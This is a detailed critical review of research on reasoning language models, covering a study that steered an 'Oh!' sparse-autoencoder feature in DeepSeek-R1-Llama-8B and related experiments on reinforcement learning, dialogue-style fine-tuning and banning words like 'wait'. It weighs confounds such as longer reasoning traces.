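Kim and colleagues made one small model more accurate on one type of arithmetic puzzle by strengthening an internal feature that normally responds to exclamations such as "Oh!". The share of puzzles it solved rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Unlike the mediation analysis, which could only show what correlates with right answers, this experiment changed something inside the model and measured the result. But the printed examples suggest that strengthening the feature also made the reasoning traces several times longer, and the paper doesn't compare accuracy at equal length. The model may have done better because it searched for longer, whether or not debate played a part.

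The steering experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, not DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. This model has less than one-eightieth as many parameters as R1 and was trained to imitate R1's reasoning, a process called distillation.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token and passes it to the next layer. In this model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Researchers have usually found the individual numbers hard to interpret, because a concept can be spread over many numbers, each of which can also contribute to other concepts.

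A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features:

f = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here h is the original vector, f lists the strength of each feature, and ĥ is an approximation of h rebuilt from those strengths. W and b are numbers the autoencoder learns, and σ sets negative or very small values to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for making ĥ close to h and penalises it for using many features at once.

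Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the same 8-billion-parameter model. On average, only about 85 features were active at a time, yet the reconstructed vectors captured 84.2% of the variance in the originals. Because each feature is rarely active, researchers can collect the passages that activate it and try to infer what it responds to.

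Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the vector. To strengthen a feature, researchers can add its direction to the model's activations while the model writes, a method called activation addition:

h′ = h + s·d

Steering adds the direction d, multiplied by a strength s, to the vector h. In a toy model with three numbers per vector, if h is (2, 0.5, −1) and d is (0.1, 0, 0.3), steering at s = 10 changes h to (3, 0.5, 2), and steering at s = −10 changes it to (1, 0.5, −4). The later layers use these new numbers, so the probabilities of the next token change. The researchers steer the model at every token it generates, without inserting any words.

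### Choosing feature 30939

Kim and colleagues used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 15, near the middle of the network. It was trained on SlimPajama, a general text collection of the kind developers use to train language models from scratch.

For each feature, the researchers gathered about 50 passages that activated it strongly. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged which of those passages came from conversations. The researchers kept a feature if more than half of its passages did and if it tended to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they chose feature 30939, which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment".

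In the sampled passages, 65.7% of the feature's activations occurred in conversation, a higher share than for about 99% of features. The feature is active on only about one in 6,000 tokens (0.016%) in the whole collection. Steering therefore turned a rare event into a constant influence on the model, which is quite different from adding an "Oh!" at an appropriate moment.

The researchers made the final choice by judgement, picking this feature because studies of human conversation connect surprise with a change of perspective. They don't report how many candidates passed their filters or whether they tried steering with any others. About 330 features are in the top 1% for conversation, so the experiment might have gone differently with another of them. The feature also isn't exclusive to conversation, since about a third of its activations came from other kinds of text, and someone working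 alone can say "Oh!" when they notice a mistake.

### Twice as many puzzles solved

In the paper's example of a Countdown puzzle, the solver has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number no more than once. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

On 1,024 such puzzles, the unsteered model was right 27.1% of the time. Strengthening the feature at +10 raised accuracy to 54.8%, and weakening it at −10 lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The researchers also tried ±5 and ±15 but left both out of the analysis. Accuracy was lower at ±15, which they attribute to excessive steering. Choosing the best of a few settings can exaggerate a result slightly, but it couldn't produce a gain of 27.7 points on this many puzzles.

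The scoring is a smaller concern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked an answer as correct if its value matched the target. A short program could have done this without error and also checked that the equation used only the given numbers. The paper's description of the scoring doesn't mention that rule, and the unsteered model breaks it in the printed example by using 2.5, 1.5 and 3. If Gemini accepted some equations that broke the rule, the accuracy figures would be too high, possibly by different amounts in each condition.

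### Would any other feature have done the same?

Kim and colleagues steered the model with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. They tested each feature on 16 random puzzles, at a steering strength of twice its highest observed activation. Feature 30939 raised accuracy much more than either group did. Accuracy averaged 4.17 points higher with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8).

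This comparison makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance to the model would double its accuracy, but it offers less support for the idea that conversation causes the improvement. The difference between the two groups is only about 15% of the gain from feature 30939, so most of that gain must come from something that conversational features don't generally share.

The groups also differed in more than conversation. A random conversational feature needed an above-average conversation ratio, a much lower threshold than the 50% used for feature 30939, and had to become active near the start of sentences. The non-conversational features could become active anywhere in a sentence. A feature that is active at the start of a sentence might influence whether the model begins a new attempt or moves on to its answer, so the 4.17 points could reflect where the features are active. Choosing non-conversational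 features that are also active at the start of sentences would have removed this difference.

Each feature was tested on only 16 puzzles, so the results for individual features are also very noisy. If a feature has no effect and the model solves 27% of puzzles on average, the score measured for that feature will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The experiment is therefore suited to comparing group averages, but not to finding out how many random features would do as well as feature 30939.

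### Changes in the text

Steering also changed how often the judge found conversational and cognitive behaviours in the traces:

| Measure | Change from 0 to +10 | Change from 0 to −10 | Adjusted for length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +2.20 | −0.83 | yes |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 | yes |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 | yes |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 | yes |
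| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 | no |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 | no |
| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 | no |
| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 | no |
| Accuracy, in percentage points | +27.7 | −3.3 | no |

The feature clearly affects the behaviours that the paper calls conversational, in the expected direction. This is useful evidence because the researchers chose the feature based on ordinary web text rather than its effect on reasoning traces.

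However, the changes in behaviour don't match the changes in accuracy very well. Weakening the feature reduced conflict and backtracking by more than strengthening it increased them, yet weakening it lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, while strengthening it raised accuracy by 27.7. If conflict or backtracking were the main source of right answers, weakening the feature should have lowered accuracy much more. The figures for conflict are hard to interpret because they have been adjusted for length, but those for backtracking are plain differences between traces of the same puzzles.

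Verification and question-answering fit somewhat better, because both rose more than twice as much as they fell. On Countdown, a model has a result to verify each time it tries another sum.

Kim and colleagues also divided the gain in accuracy with a mediation model like their earlier one. The indirect effect through verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining was .066 (6.6 percentage points), and the direct effect of steering was .228. These add up to .294, slightly more than the measured gain of .277, so the full mediation model probably contains another path with a small negative effect. They interpret the direct effect, which is more than three-quarters of the sum, as a sign that conversation helps the reasoning model explore possible solutions. But it would also include any benefit from longer traces that the counts don't capture.

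### Do more features mean more perspectives?

According to the paper, steering also made the model draw on a wider range of personality and expertise. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled 5,455 of the 32,768 features as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise, using a short description of each feature. The researchers counted how many different features of each kind became active in each trace. After adjustment for length, traces steered at +10 activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features than unsteered traces.

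The "societies of thought" paper also measured entropy, which is higher when activations are spread evenly over many features than when a few features dominate. With the same adjustment, entropy rose by 0.262 for personality features and 0.096 for expertise features. The printed formula for entropy uses raw token counts instead of proportions, but this is probably a misprint, because the reported values are too small to have come from raw counts.

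The expertise features that steering made more active give little evidence of more varied voices. The supplement lists 16 of them, and 13 have descriptions about numbers, equations or other mathematics. A model that tries more calculations will naturally activate more of these. Two others are described as concerning alternative medical treatments and automotive engineering. Neither subject seems useful for an arithmetic puzzle, so these descriptions probably don't capture what the features do here.

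Two features appear in both lists under different descriptions. Feature 26139 is about "social interaction and community engagement" in the personality list and about the properties of integers in the expertise list. Feature 14476 is about emotional or sensational themes in the first list and about quantities and units in the second. In arithmetic text, the mathematical descriptions are much more plausible, but the paper's main text cites both features as examples of increased personality-related activity.

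The measurement may also be flawed. The researchers recorded features at layer 15, the same layer where they added the steering direction, and the paper doesn't state whether they were still adding it while recording. If they were, the added direction may have activated some features directly, whatever the text contained.

### A debate, or a longer search?

The supplement shows the model's attempts at one puzzle, which asks it to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model writes a paragraph of about 120 words, tries a few operations and gives an equation that doesn't equal 75. With steering at −10, it writes a similar paragraph, miscopies 52 as 54 and also gets the answer wrong.

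At +10 the trace begins "Okay, so I have this problem" and runs to more than 600 words, even with a long section omitted from the middle. The model tries and rejects differences, products and quotients. It eventually finds that 46 + 54 is 100 and 52 − 77 is −25, which add up to 75. The printed text contains the word "wait" nine times and "oh" once. Strengthening an "Oh!" feature thus produced the hesitant style R1 is known for, and not just the word itself.

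That style seems normal for this model. In an example from Galichin and colleagues, the unsteered model answers a simple question about coordinates with about 1,500 tokens, starting with the same six words. So the short paragraph in the Countdown example is the unusual one. Something about the puzzle or the prompt may have kept the model from starting its usual long reasoning, and steering may have restored it.

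Some unsteered traces were probably longer than the printed one. Weakening the feature removed an average of 2.3 verifications and 1.1 backtracks per trace, and a count can't fall below zero, so the average unsteered trace must have had at least that many. The printed example has fewer checks than this. The unsteered model may have written a short paragraph for some puzzles and a long search for others. If so, steering could have raised accuracy just by making long searches more common.

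Making more attempts would help in Countdown. With four numbers there are 24 orders, 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, or 7,680 arrangements if the solver uses every number, though many are equivalent. The solver can easily tell when an attempt has worked, so extra attempts do little harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the model always recognises a correct result. Sixteen attempts would solve 28% of puzzles and 40 would solve 55%. Making two and a half times as many attempts would thus produce a gain like the one in the paper, even if the attempts themselves were no better.

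The paper controls for length when it compares conversational behaviours and the diversity of features, but it doesn't report a length control in its analyses of accuracy. The comparison of random features adjusts only for the puzzle, and the paper describes no length adjustment for the mediation model of steering.

Even if longer reasoning explains the gain in accuracy, strengthening the feature still caused it. Saying "wait" may be how the model avoids settling on a bad answer, and controlling for length would then remove part of the real effect. But Kim and colleagues claim that better reasoning doesn't come from extended computation alone, and a gain that comes entirely from longer computation can't support that claim.

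Researchers could separate the explanations by running the puzzles with and without steering, and with and without "Okay, so I have this problem" as the fixed opening of the model's reply. If the opening alone raised accuracy to about 55%, steering would have contributed little beyond starting the long search. If steering still helped after that opening, researchers could stop every trace at the same number of tokens, such as 500 or 2,000, and ask for an answer. If the steered model were still more accurate at equal length, that would be good evidence that the feature improves the search itself.

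The researchers could get a partial answer from the existing data. The 600 random features produced 9,600 attempts, which they could use to check whether the features that lengthened the traces most also raised accuracy most.

### Steering other reasoning features

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also steered the same small model towards more doubt or backtracking, but without an autoencoder. They generated traces for 500 tasks, had GPT-4o label the behaviour in each passage, and subtracted the model's overall average activation from its average during each behaviour. On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting direction for backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing examples made the model do that more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The method worked in three distilled models, but the study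 measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the extra backtracking led to more right answers.

Directions of this kind may represent more than particular words. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a direction taken from the original Llama model made the distilled model backtrack, but not the original Llama. The effect had no simple explanation in terms of individual tokens. A feature found in ordinary text can therefore take on a new role once a model has learned to reason at length, which makes it more plausible that an "Oh!" feature would affect reasoning.

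Galichin and colleagues did measure accuracy. They looked for features that become active near a set of ten words typical of R1's reasoning, inspected 200 candidates, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. In a first test on MATH-500, 9 of the 46 raised accuracy by at least half a point when strengthened, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. They then tested seven features more fully. Three of those are shown here with the unsteered model; the accuracy figures are for the majority answer among four attempts.

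| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 | 50.0% | 7,900 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 52.0% | 8,500 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 51.0% | 9,000 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 53.0% | 7,500 |

The paper's abstract reports that strengthening conversational features raised accuracy by 2.2% and made traces 20.5% longer, but the two figures come from different features. On MATH-500, strengthening feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and made traces about 5% longer, while strengthening feature 16778 raised accuracy by only 0.8 points and made traces 20.5% longer. The introduction also pairs figures from different features for the other two tests.

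Kim and colleagues' best evidence is feature 61104, which is associated with uncertainty. Strengthening it raised accuracy on all three tests while making the traces slightly shorter, so more computation can't explain the gains. But the gains are small. The 13.4-point gain on AIME 2024, a competition paper with 30 problems, amounts to four problems. The researchers also chose this feature from 46 partly because it looked promising on MATH-500, so some of the gain on that test could be luck.

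In these results, strengthening a reasoning feature usually added a few points at most when the same model was already writing thousands of tokens. The doubling of accuracy on Countdown is easier to understand if the model often wasn't reasoning at length there to begin with. This comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks and features differ.

### Do such features track reasoning or words?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across these combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, with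 the autoencoder trained by Galichin and colleagues, the figures were 77% on one collection of reasoning text and 59% on the other.

The researchers examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then tried to activate it with text that contained no reasoning and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. It had up to ten rounds. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

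This test is severe because a language model with ten attempts could probably find exceptions for most features, including useful ones, and a paraphrase that removes every hesitation may also remove some of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their method would miss. They did not test feature 30939, but nobody disputes that it responds to words like "Oh!". They argue that strengthening a word detector can change a model's style without affecting any real reflection.

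A change of style can still affect the answer, because a model's earlier output influences what it generates next. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that in another distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, inserting one "wait" made further uses of the word up to 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. A slight increase in hesitation could therefore grow into a long, hesitant trace, even if the steered feature detected only exclamations.

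Ma and colleagues also strengthened three features in Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. On AIME, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and 10.0% with another, and stayed the same with the third. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. A fall of 24 points is large, although Ma and colleagues describe these as "minimal changes" in their abstract. The steering may have been too strong for that model. Still, strengthening a feature that is typical of reasoning text doesn't reliably improve reasoning.

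### Taking the words away

If conversational markers are important for accuracy, banning them should reduce it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tried this on several models, including QwQ-32B. Their list of banned words includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "oh". Whenever the model was about to generate a listed word, the program reduced that word's probability to almost zero, so the model had to continue with something else.

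| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.25% | 7,542 | 73.33% | 14,142 | 66.67% | 15,240 |
| Words banned | 95.50% | 5,267 | 71.33% | 11,907 | 68.00% | 10,548 |
| Prompted to skip its reasoning | 72.50% | 4,265 | 46.67% | 7,980 | 40.00% | 8,167 |

Without the words, QwQ-32B wrote 16% to 31% less and did about as well as before on these mathematics competitions. Some models lost accuracy on other tasks. The largest drop was on a test of reasoning about images, where the vision model Kimi-VL fell from 34.75% to 27.50%.

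The result shows that QwQ-32B doesn't need the vocabulary of debate for hard mathematics, but it may still need to check its work. In one example, another model, Qwen3-32B, still discards a false solution and verifies the final numbers under the ban. Its original trace works through essentially the same algebra five times, so the ban seems to have removed repetition and kept the useful checks. It is unclear how many conflicts and voices the judge used by Kim and colleagues would find in such a trace, since its prompts rely partly on words like "wait" and "but".

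The last row of the table shows that a shorter trace isn't always harmless. How the model used its tokens evidently mattered more than how many it used. On AMC 2023, the model used about 1,000 fewer tokens when prompted to skip its reasoning than it did under the word ban, but its accuracy was 23 points lower.

On AIME 2025, the distilled Qwen3 models lost more than 12 points under the ban, while Qwen3-32B, which had gone through reinforcement learning, lost only about 2. On the easier AMC 2023, the two kinds of model lost similar amounts. The difficulty of the problems may explain why *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found little harm from discouraging similar words in a small distilled model, which shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens. Its problems covered a range of difficulty and may have been easier than AIME.

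Wang and colleagues suggest that a distilled model learns a particular form of reasoning by imitation and relies heavily on the words that connect its steps. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B also learned by imitation, so it may respond to an "Oh!" feature much more strongly than R1 or QwQ-32B would. Nobody has published the same steering experiment on either of those two models.

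## Does training for right answers produce dialogue, and does dialogue speed training

When Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for right answers, its written reasoning became more conversational. In a second experiment, models first trained to imitate written dialogues learned faster than models first trained to imitate monologues. Both results are useful evidence, but neither isolates the effect of dialogue. The model in the first experiment already tended to check and revise its work, according to an earlier study. In the second experiment, the dialogues seem to have contained more mistakes and corrections than the monologues, and training on correction without any conversation produced a similar head start in the earlier study.

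### Rewarding right answers

The first experiment began with Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model of about three billion parameters. Kim and colleagues had it solve Countdown puzzles and scored each attempt with the formula

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are between the proper markers. A wrong answer in the right format therefore scores 0.1, and a conversational style adds nothing to the score.

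The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). At each step the model made four attempts at each of 128 puzzles. A second network estimated how much reward to expect, and the difference between the actual and expected reward is the advantage, A. For each token, PPO tries to increase

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If an attempt went better than expected, making its tokens more probable increases this quantity, but only until r reaches 1 + ε. The limit stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The method doesn't identify which words were responsible for a success.

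Accuracy on 1,024 separate test puzzles rose from near zero to about 58% after 250 steps. The supplement gives a final reward of .5665 for the same set-up, which implies an accuracy of 52% to 57% if every right answer was correctly formatted. Different test puzzles may explain the small gap. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had already trained the same model on the same game for 250 steps and reached about 60%, so the improvement is not in doubt.

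Question-answering appeared first and grew fastest, followed by conflict and perspective shifts. Question-answering and conflict kept rising, while perspective shifts peaked around step 160 and then declined. Kim and colleagues suggest they declined because the model had learned to reach answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation stayed low throughout, which is unsurprising because a failed sum in this puzzle is wrong and rarely leaves anything to reconcile.

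Verification also rose steeply, in step with question-answering. They probably rose together partly because the judge counted failed sums in both categories. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a classifier that avoids this problem by putting each reasoning step in exactly one category.

The experiment supports the claim that dialogue-like text can increase without a direct reward, but it doesn't show that the dialogue caused the rise in accuracy. Kim and colleagues don't report controlling these counts for response length. In the run by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen's responses became much longer at around step 30, just as its accuracy began to rise sharply, so length could account for some of the increase in dialogue. The experiment also had no comparison run with a different reward. If a model rewarded only for format had developed as much dialogue, the reward for right answers could not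 be the explanation.

### What the model wrote at steps 40 and 120

Kim and colleagues illustrate the change with two traces from the same training run. At step 40, the model has to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28; one solution is 53 + 28 + 12 − 64. It lists ten expressions without working any of them out, and nine use numbers it wasn't given. It then settles on 53 − 12 − 3, which is 38.

At step 120, the model has to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. This time it tries eight sums and notes after each that the result isn't 14. Between attempts it makes remarks such as "It seems like we need to rethink our approach". The judge assigned the sums to one voice and most of the remarks to another, which it described as an evaluator that steps back to look for patterns of failure.

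The second trace is better because the model now uses the right numbers and compares its results with the target. But it still fails to solve the puzzle. It writes that the puzzle "might be impossible" and stops after announcing an answer, without giving one. The expression 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) solves the puzzle.

The model never tries multiplication, and its eight attempts contain only four different sums. Three attempts are versions of a sum that comes to 37, and three are versions of one that comes to 163, though the model makes arithmetic errors in some of them. Right after the remark about rethinking, it repeats its fourth attempt with the numbers reordered. The supposed evaluator points out that the search is failing but does not improve it. Other traces from step 120 may well be more productive, but the paper offers this one as its example of two personas at work.

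Kim and colleagues also treat the word "we" as a sign that the two personas recognise themselves as a group. But "we" is common in mathematical writing, and the paper's own examples of monologues use it, including one that begins "To solve this problem, we need to use the relationship".

The personality descriptions in the main text and the supplement don't match either. The main text describes one of the two voices as high in openness and extraversion, but in the supplement the voices score only 1.5 and 2.0 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5, and the higher openness score is 3.5. The main text may be based on a different trace.

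### Was the habit there before training?

The idea that a model discovers self-questioning through reinforcement learning goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first giving it examples of worked solutions. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written.

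Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether this behaviour was new. They gave 500 mathematics problems to base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and used a keyword search and a language model to look for self-reflection in the responses. Nearly all the base models already showed some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, on which R1 was also built. One V3-Base response contains the stage direction "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

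That stage direction resembles informal online writing more than a mathematics textbook, which slightly favours the view of Kim and colleagues that markers such as "wait" come from conversation. But the model learned to write this way by predicting human text, before any training that rewarded right answers. R1-Zero produced self-reflection more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

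Qwen is a particularly poor choice for showing that a behaviour arises from nothing. The Qwen2.5 base models that Liu and colleagues tested always answered questions without a special prompt, so the researchers suspected that the models' original training text included question-answer pairs. Gandhi and colleagues found that the Qwen-2.5-3B base model already showed more verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining than Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B, and even more than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

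With the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% on Countdown, while the small Llama reached about 30% and showed little of the four behaviours at any point. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks is never rewarded for it.

Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't reliably produce these habits, though it did in a model that already had them to some degree. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, but they describe the development of conversational behaviours only for Qwen. They say the change happened "spontaneously", which would be much easier to accept if they had shown the same rise in an untuned Llama.

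### Can training reward long failures?

Some of the growth in dialogue could also be a side effect of the training method. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard version divides each response's influence by its length. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token receives a push of −0.01 in a 100-token response but only −0.0025 in a 400-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less, so wrong responses tend to get longer.

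The popular open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues examined also divide by length. Kim and colleagues used an open-source program too, and found that PPO and GRPO gave similar final rewards (.5665 and .5747). If their program had this bias, it could have encouraged long, unsuccessful searches like the one at step 120, in which the judge counted almost every failed sum as a conflict. Counting conflicts separately in successful and failed traces would help to settle this. If conflict had risen as much in the successful ones, the bias would be a poor explanation.

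### A head start from written dialogues

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether dialogue is useful. Kim and colleagues had an instruction-tuned model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, write 3,600 conversations in which two, three or four characters solve a problem together. They kept 600 that reached the right answer, 200 for each group size, and had the same model write 600 correct monologues about the same problems. They trained one copy of each small base model to reproduce 500 of the dialogues and another copy to reproduce 500 of the monologues, holding back the rest for validation. They then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

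| Base model | Step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

These differences are large and appear in two families of models. With 1,024 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles is very unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points, but chance differences between training runs might. Reinforcement learning involves random choices at every step, and a small model's accuracy can rise steeply once it finds a workable method. If one run starts to improve ten steps before another, the two may be far apart at step 40 and equal soon afterwards. Neither the text nor the captions mention repeated runs, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same condition would differ. The Llama result at step 150 is harder to explain this way, because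 the gap had widened over 80 steps.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the training ended. According to the main text, the models that began with dialogues "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", meaning they level off at a higher accuracy. The caption to the chart of the same experiment describes the dialogue group as faster, "though both eventually converge". The text gives no accuracy at step 250 for either group.

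The caption is probably right about Qwen, since even the model without any preparation eventually catches up, according to another caption. The case for Llama is less clear. According to the main text, its monologue version levels off at around 18%, so it would have had to more than double its accuracy in the last 100 steps to converge. The abstract's claim that dialogue speeds up improvement is consistent with both the caption and the main text, and is safer to cite.

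### Several voices, or more corrections?

Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational structure itself drives the improvement, because both groups saw the same problems and the same right answers. But the two sets of texts differed in more than the number of speakers. The characters in the dialogues were told not to be too polite and that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning", while the instructions for the monologues were only to reason step by step.

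In the paper's short Countdown example, the characters in the dialogue reach 20 instead of 32, notice the problem and recalculate, while the solver in the monologue finds the right combination at once and confirms it. A small model usually can't solve a Countdown puzzle on the first try, so it needs to learn what to do after a failure, which only the dialogue shows.

The supplement has three longer pairs of examples, which are less one-sided. In a problem about common divisors, one character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers, another objects with "Wait a second", and the first admits the oversight. The monologue doesn't contain this mistake. In the other two pairs, about assigning outfits and swapping balls, the characters don't correct each other and mostly take turns continuing one line of reasoning. The methods section describes the dialogues as being about Countdown, but none of these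 three problems is a Countdown puzzle, so it is uncertain what the models practised on.

The conversations and monologues also differ in length. In the outfit problem, the conversation is about twice as long as the monologue, even without the descriptions of the characters. For Llama, the researchers merged the characters' contributions into a single block of reasoning to make the lengths more comparable, but this would have removed only the markers between speakers, not the extra words. Llama, the model with the larger gap, therefore learned from text in which the speakers were less clearly separated.

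Gandhi and colleagues ran several of the comparisons missing here, with the same two base models and the same game. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sets of worked solutions that displayed chosen habits and avoided others. The solutions contained no conversations among characters. One set used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other habit, and one used all four habits. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from one of the sets, then applied reinforcement learning.

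| What Llama-3.2-3B learned from first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other habits | similar to Qwen's 60%, or higher |
| Solutions with all four habits but wrong answers | the same as with right answers |
| Empty reasoning | about 30–35% |
| Meaningless filler as long as the four-habit solutions | about 30–35% |

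Text that showed how to abandon a failed attempt thus roughly doubled Llama's final accuracy, even though it didn't have several speakers. The filler result supports Kim and colleagues, because it suggests that their dialogues didn't help merely by being longer. Filler is a weak substitute for extra reasoning, but the result does show that room to write isn't enough by itself.

Dialogue helped Llama more than Qwen, possibly because Qwen already had the habit of checking and backtracking. Llama lacked that habit and may have learned it from the dialogues. This explanation fits the figures at least as well as a benefit from multiple perspectives does. Distinguishing between the two would require monologues with as many mistakes and corrections as the dialogues, and neither study made that comparison.

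Kim and colleagues argue in their discussion that the benefit comes from how conversation organises reasoning, not from the correctness of the examples. Their own experiment can't show this, because every example in both groups reached a right answer. Gandhi and colleagues' wrong-answer condition does support the idea, at least for habits such as backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the habits had to come from Countdown examples. They searched a collection of mathematical web pages for documents that showed the four behaviours, rewrote them in a question-thought-answer format, and continued Llama's pretraining on them. For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama on documents that showed little of the behaviours, rewritten in the same way. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on the four behaviours did about as well as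 Qwen, while the control improved only a little. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on training on Countdown examples beforehand.

One of their observations complicates the idea that talk makes the model accurate. Early in training, Qwen commented on its attempts, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until one worked, without evaluating them in words. The decline in perspective shifts that Kim and colleagues saw after step 160 may be a similar change. Putting checks into words could help a model learn to search and become unnecessary once it has learned.

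### From arithmetic to political claims

Kim and colleagues next asked whether practice with dialogue carries over to a different task. They took models that had learned from conversations about Countdown and trained them by reinforcement learning to classify 23,299 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, as true, half true or false. Early in training, these models improved faster than the comparison models.

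The comparison models had received no preliminary training. This is a serious weakness because monologues also helped in the Countdown experiment. According to the caption, base models without fine-tuning learned more slowly there than models prepared with either dialogues or monologues. The advantage on PolitiFact could therefore come from general practice with reasoning, or from learning the expected answer format. Including a group prepared with monologues would have addressed this, and the researchers already had such models.

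The preparation also differed in that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues for this test, so the prepared models had learned from a more capable model, which the comparison models had not. The text reports that the gains came faster but gives no accuracy figures.

Judging whether a politician's statement is true is an odd test of reasoning, because the answer depends mostly on facts. A model of three billion parameters may not have learned those facts, and it can't supply a missing one by questioning itself. It can also raise its score by learning which label is most common. The result shows that some kind of preparation on arithmetic puzzles can speed up training on a very different task, but it provides little evidence about the effect of dialogue.

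### Training a model to hold a dialogue

Other researchers have deliberately trained larger models to use dialogue. *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to teach QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to reason as a conversation among distinct characters in a described setting. Both have about ten times as many parameters as the models in the Countdown experiments.

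They began by looking for weaknesses in the usual style of reasoning. Their test joins several unrelated questions into one prompt, so that the model has to change methods between questions and still concentrate on each. The results for QwQ-32B before any dialogue training show how hard this is:

| Questions in one prompt | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.62% | 74.38% | 65.94% |
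| 5 | 93.85% | 47.71% | 55.43% |
| 10 | 89.63% | 26.67% | 45.66% |

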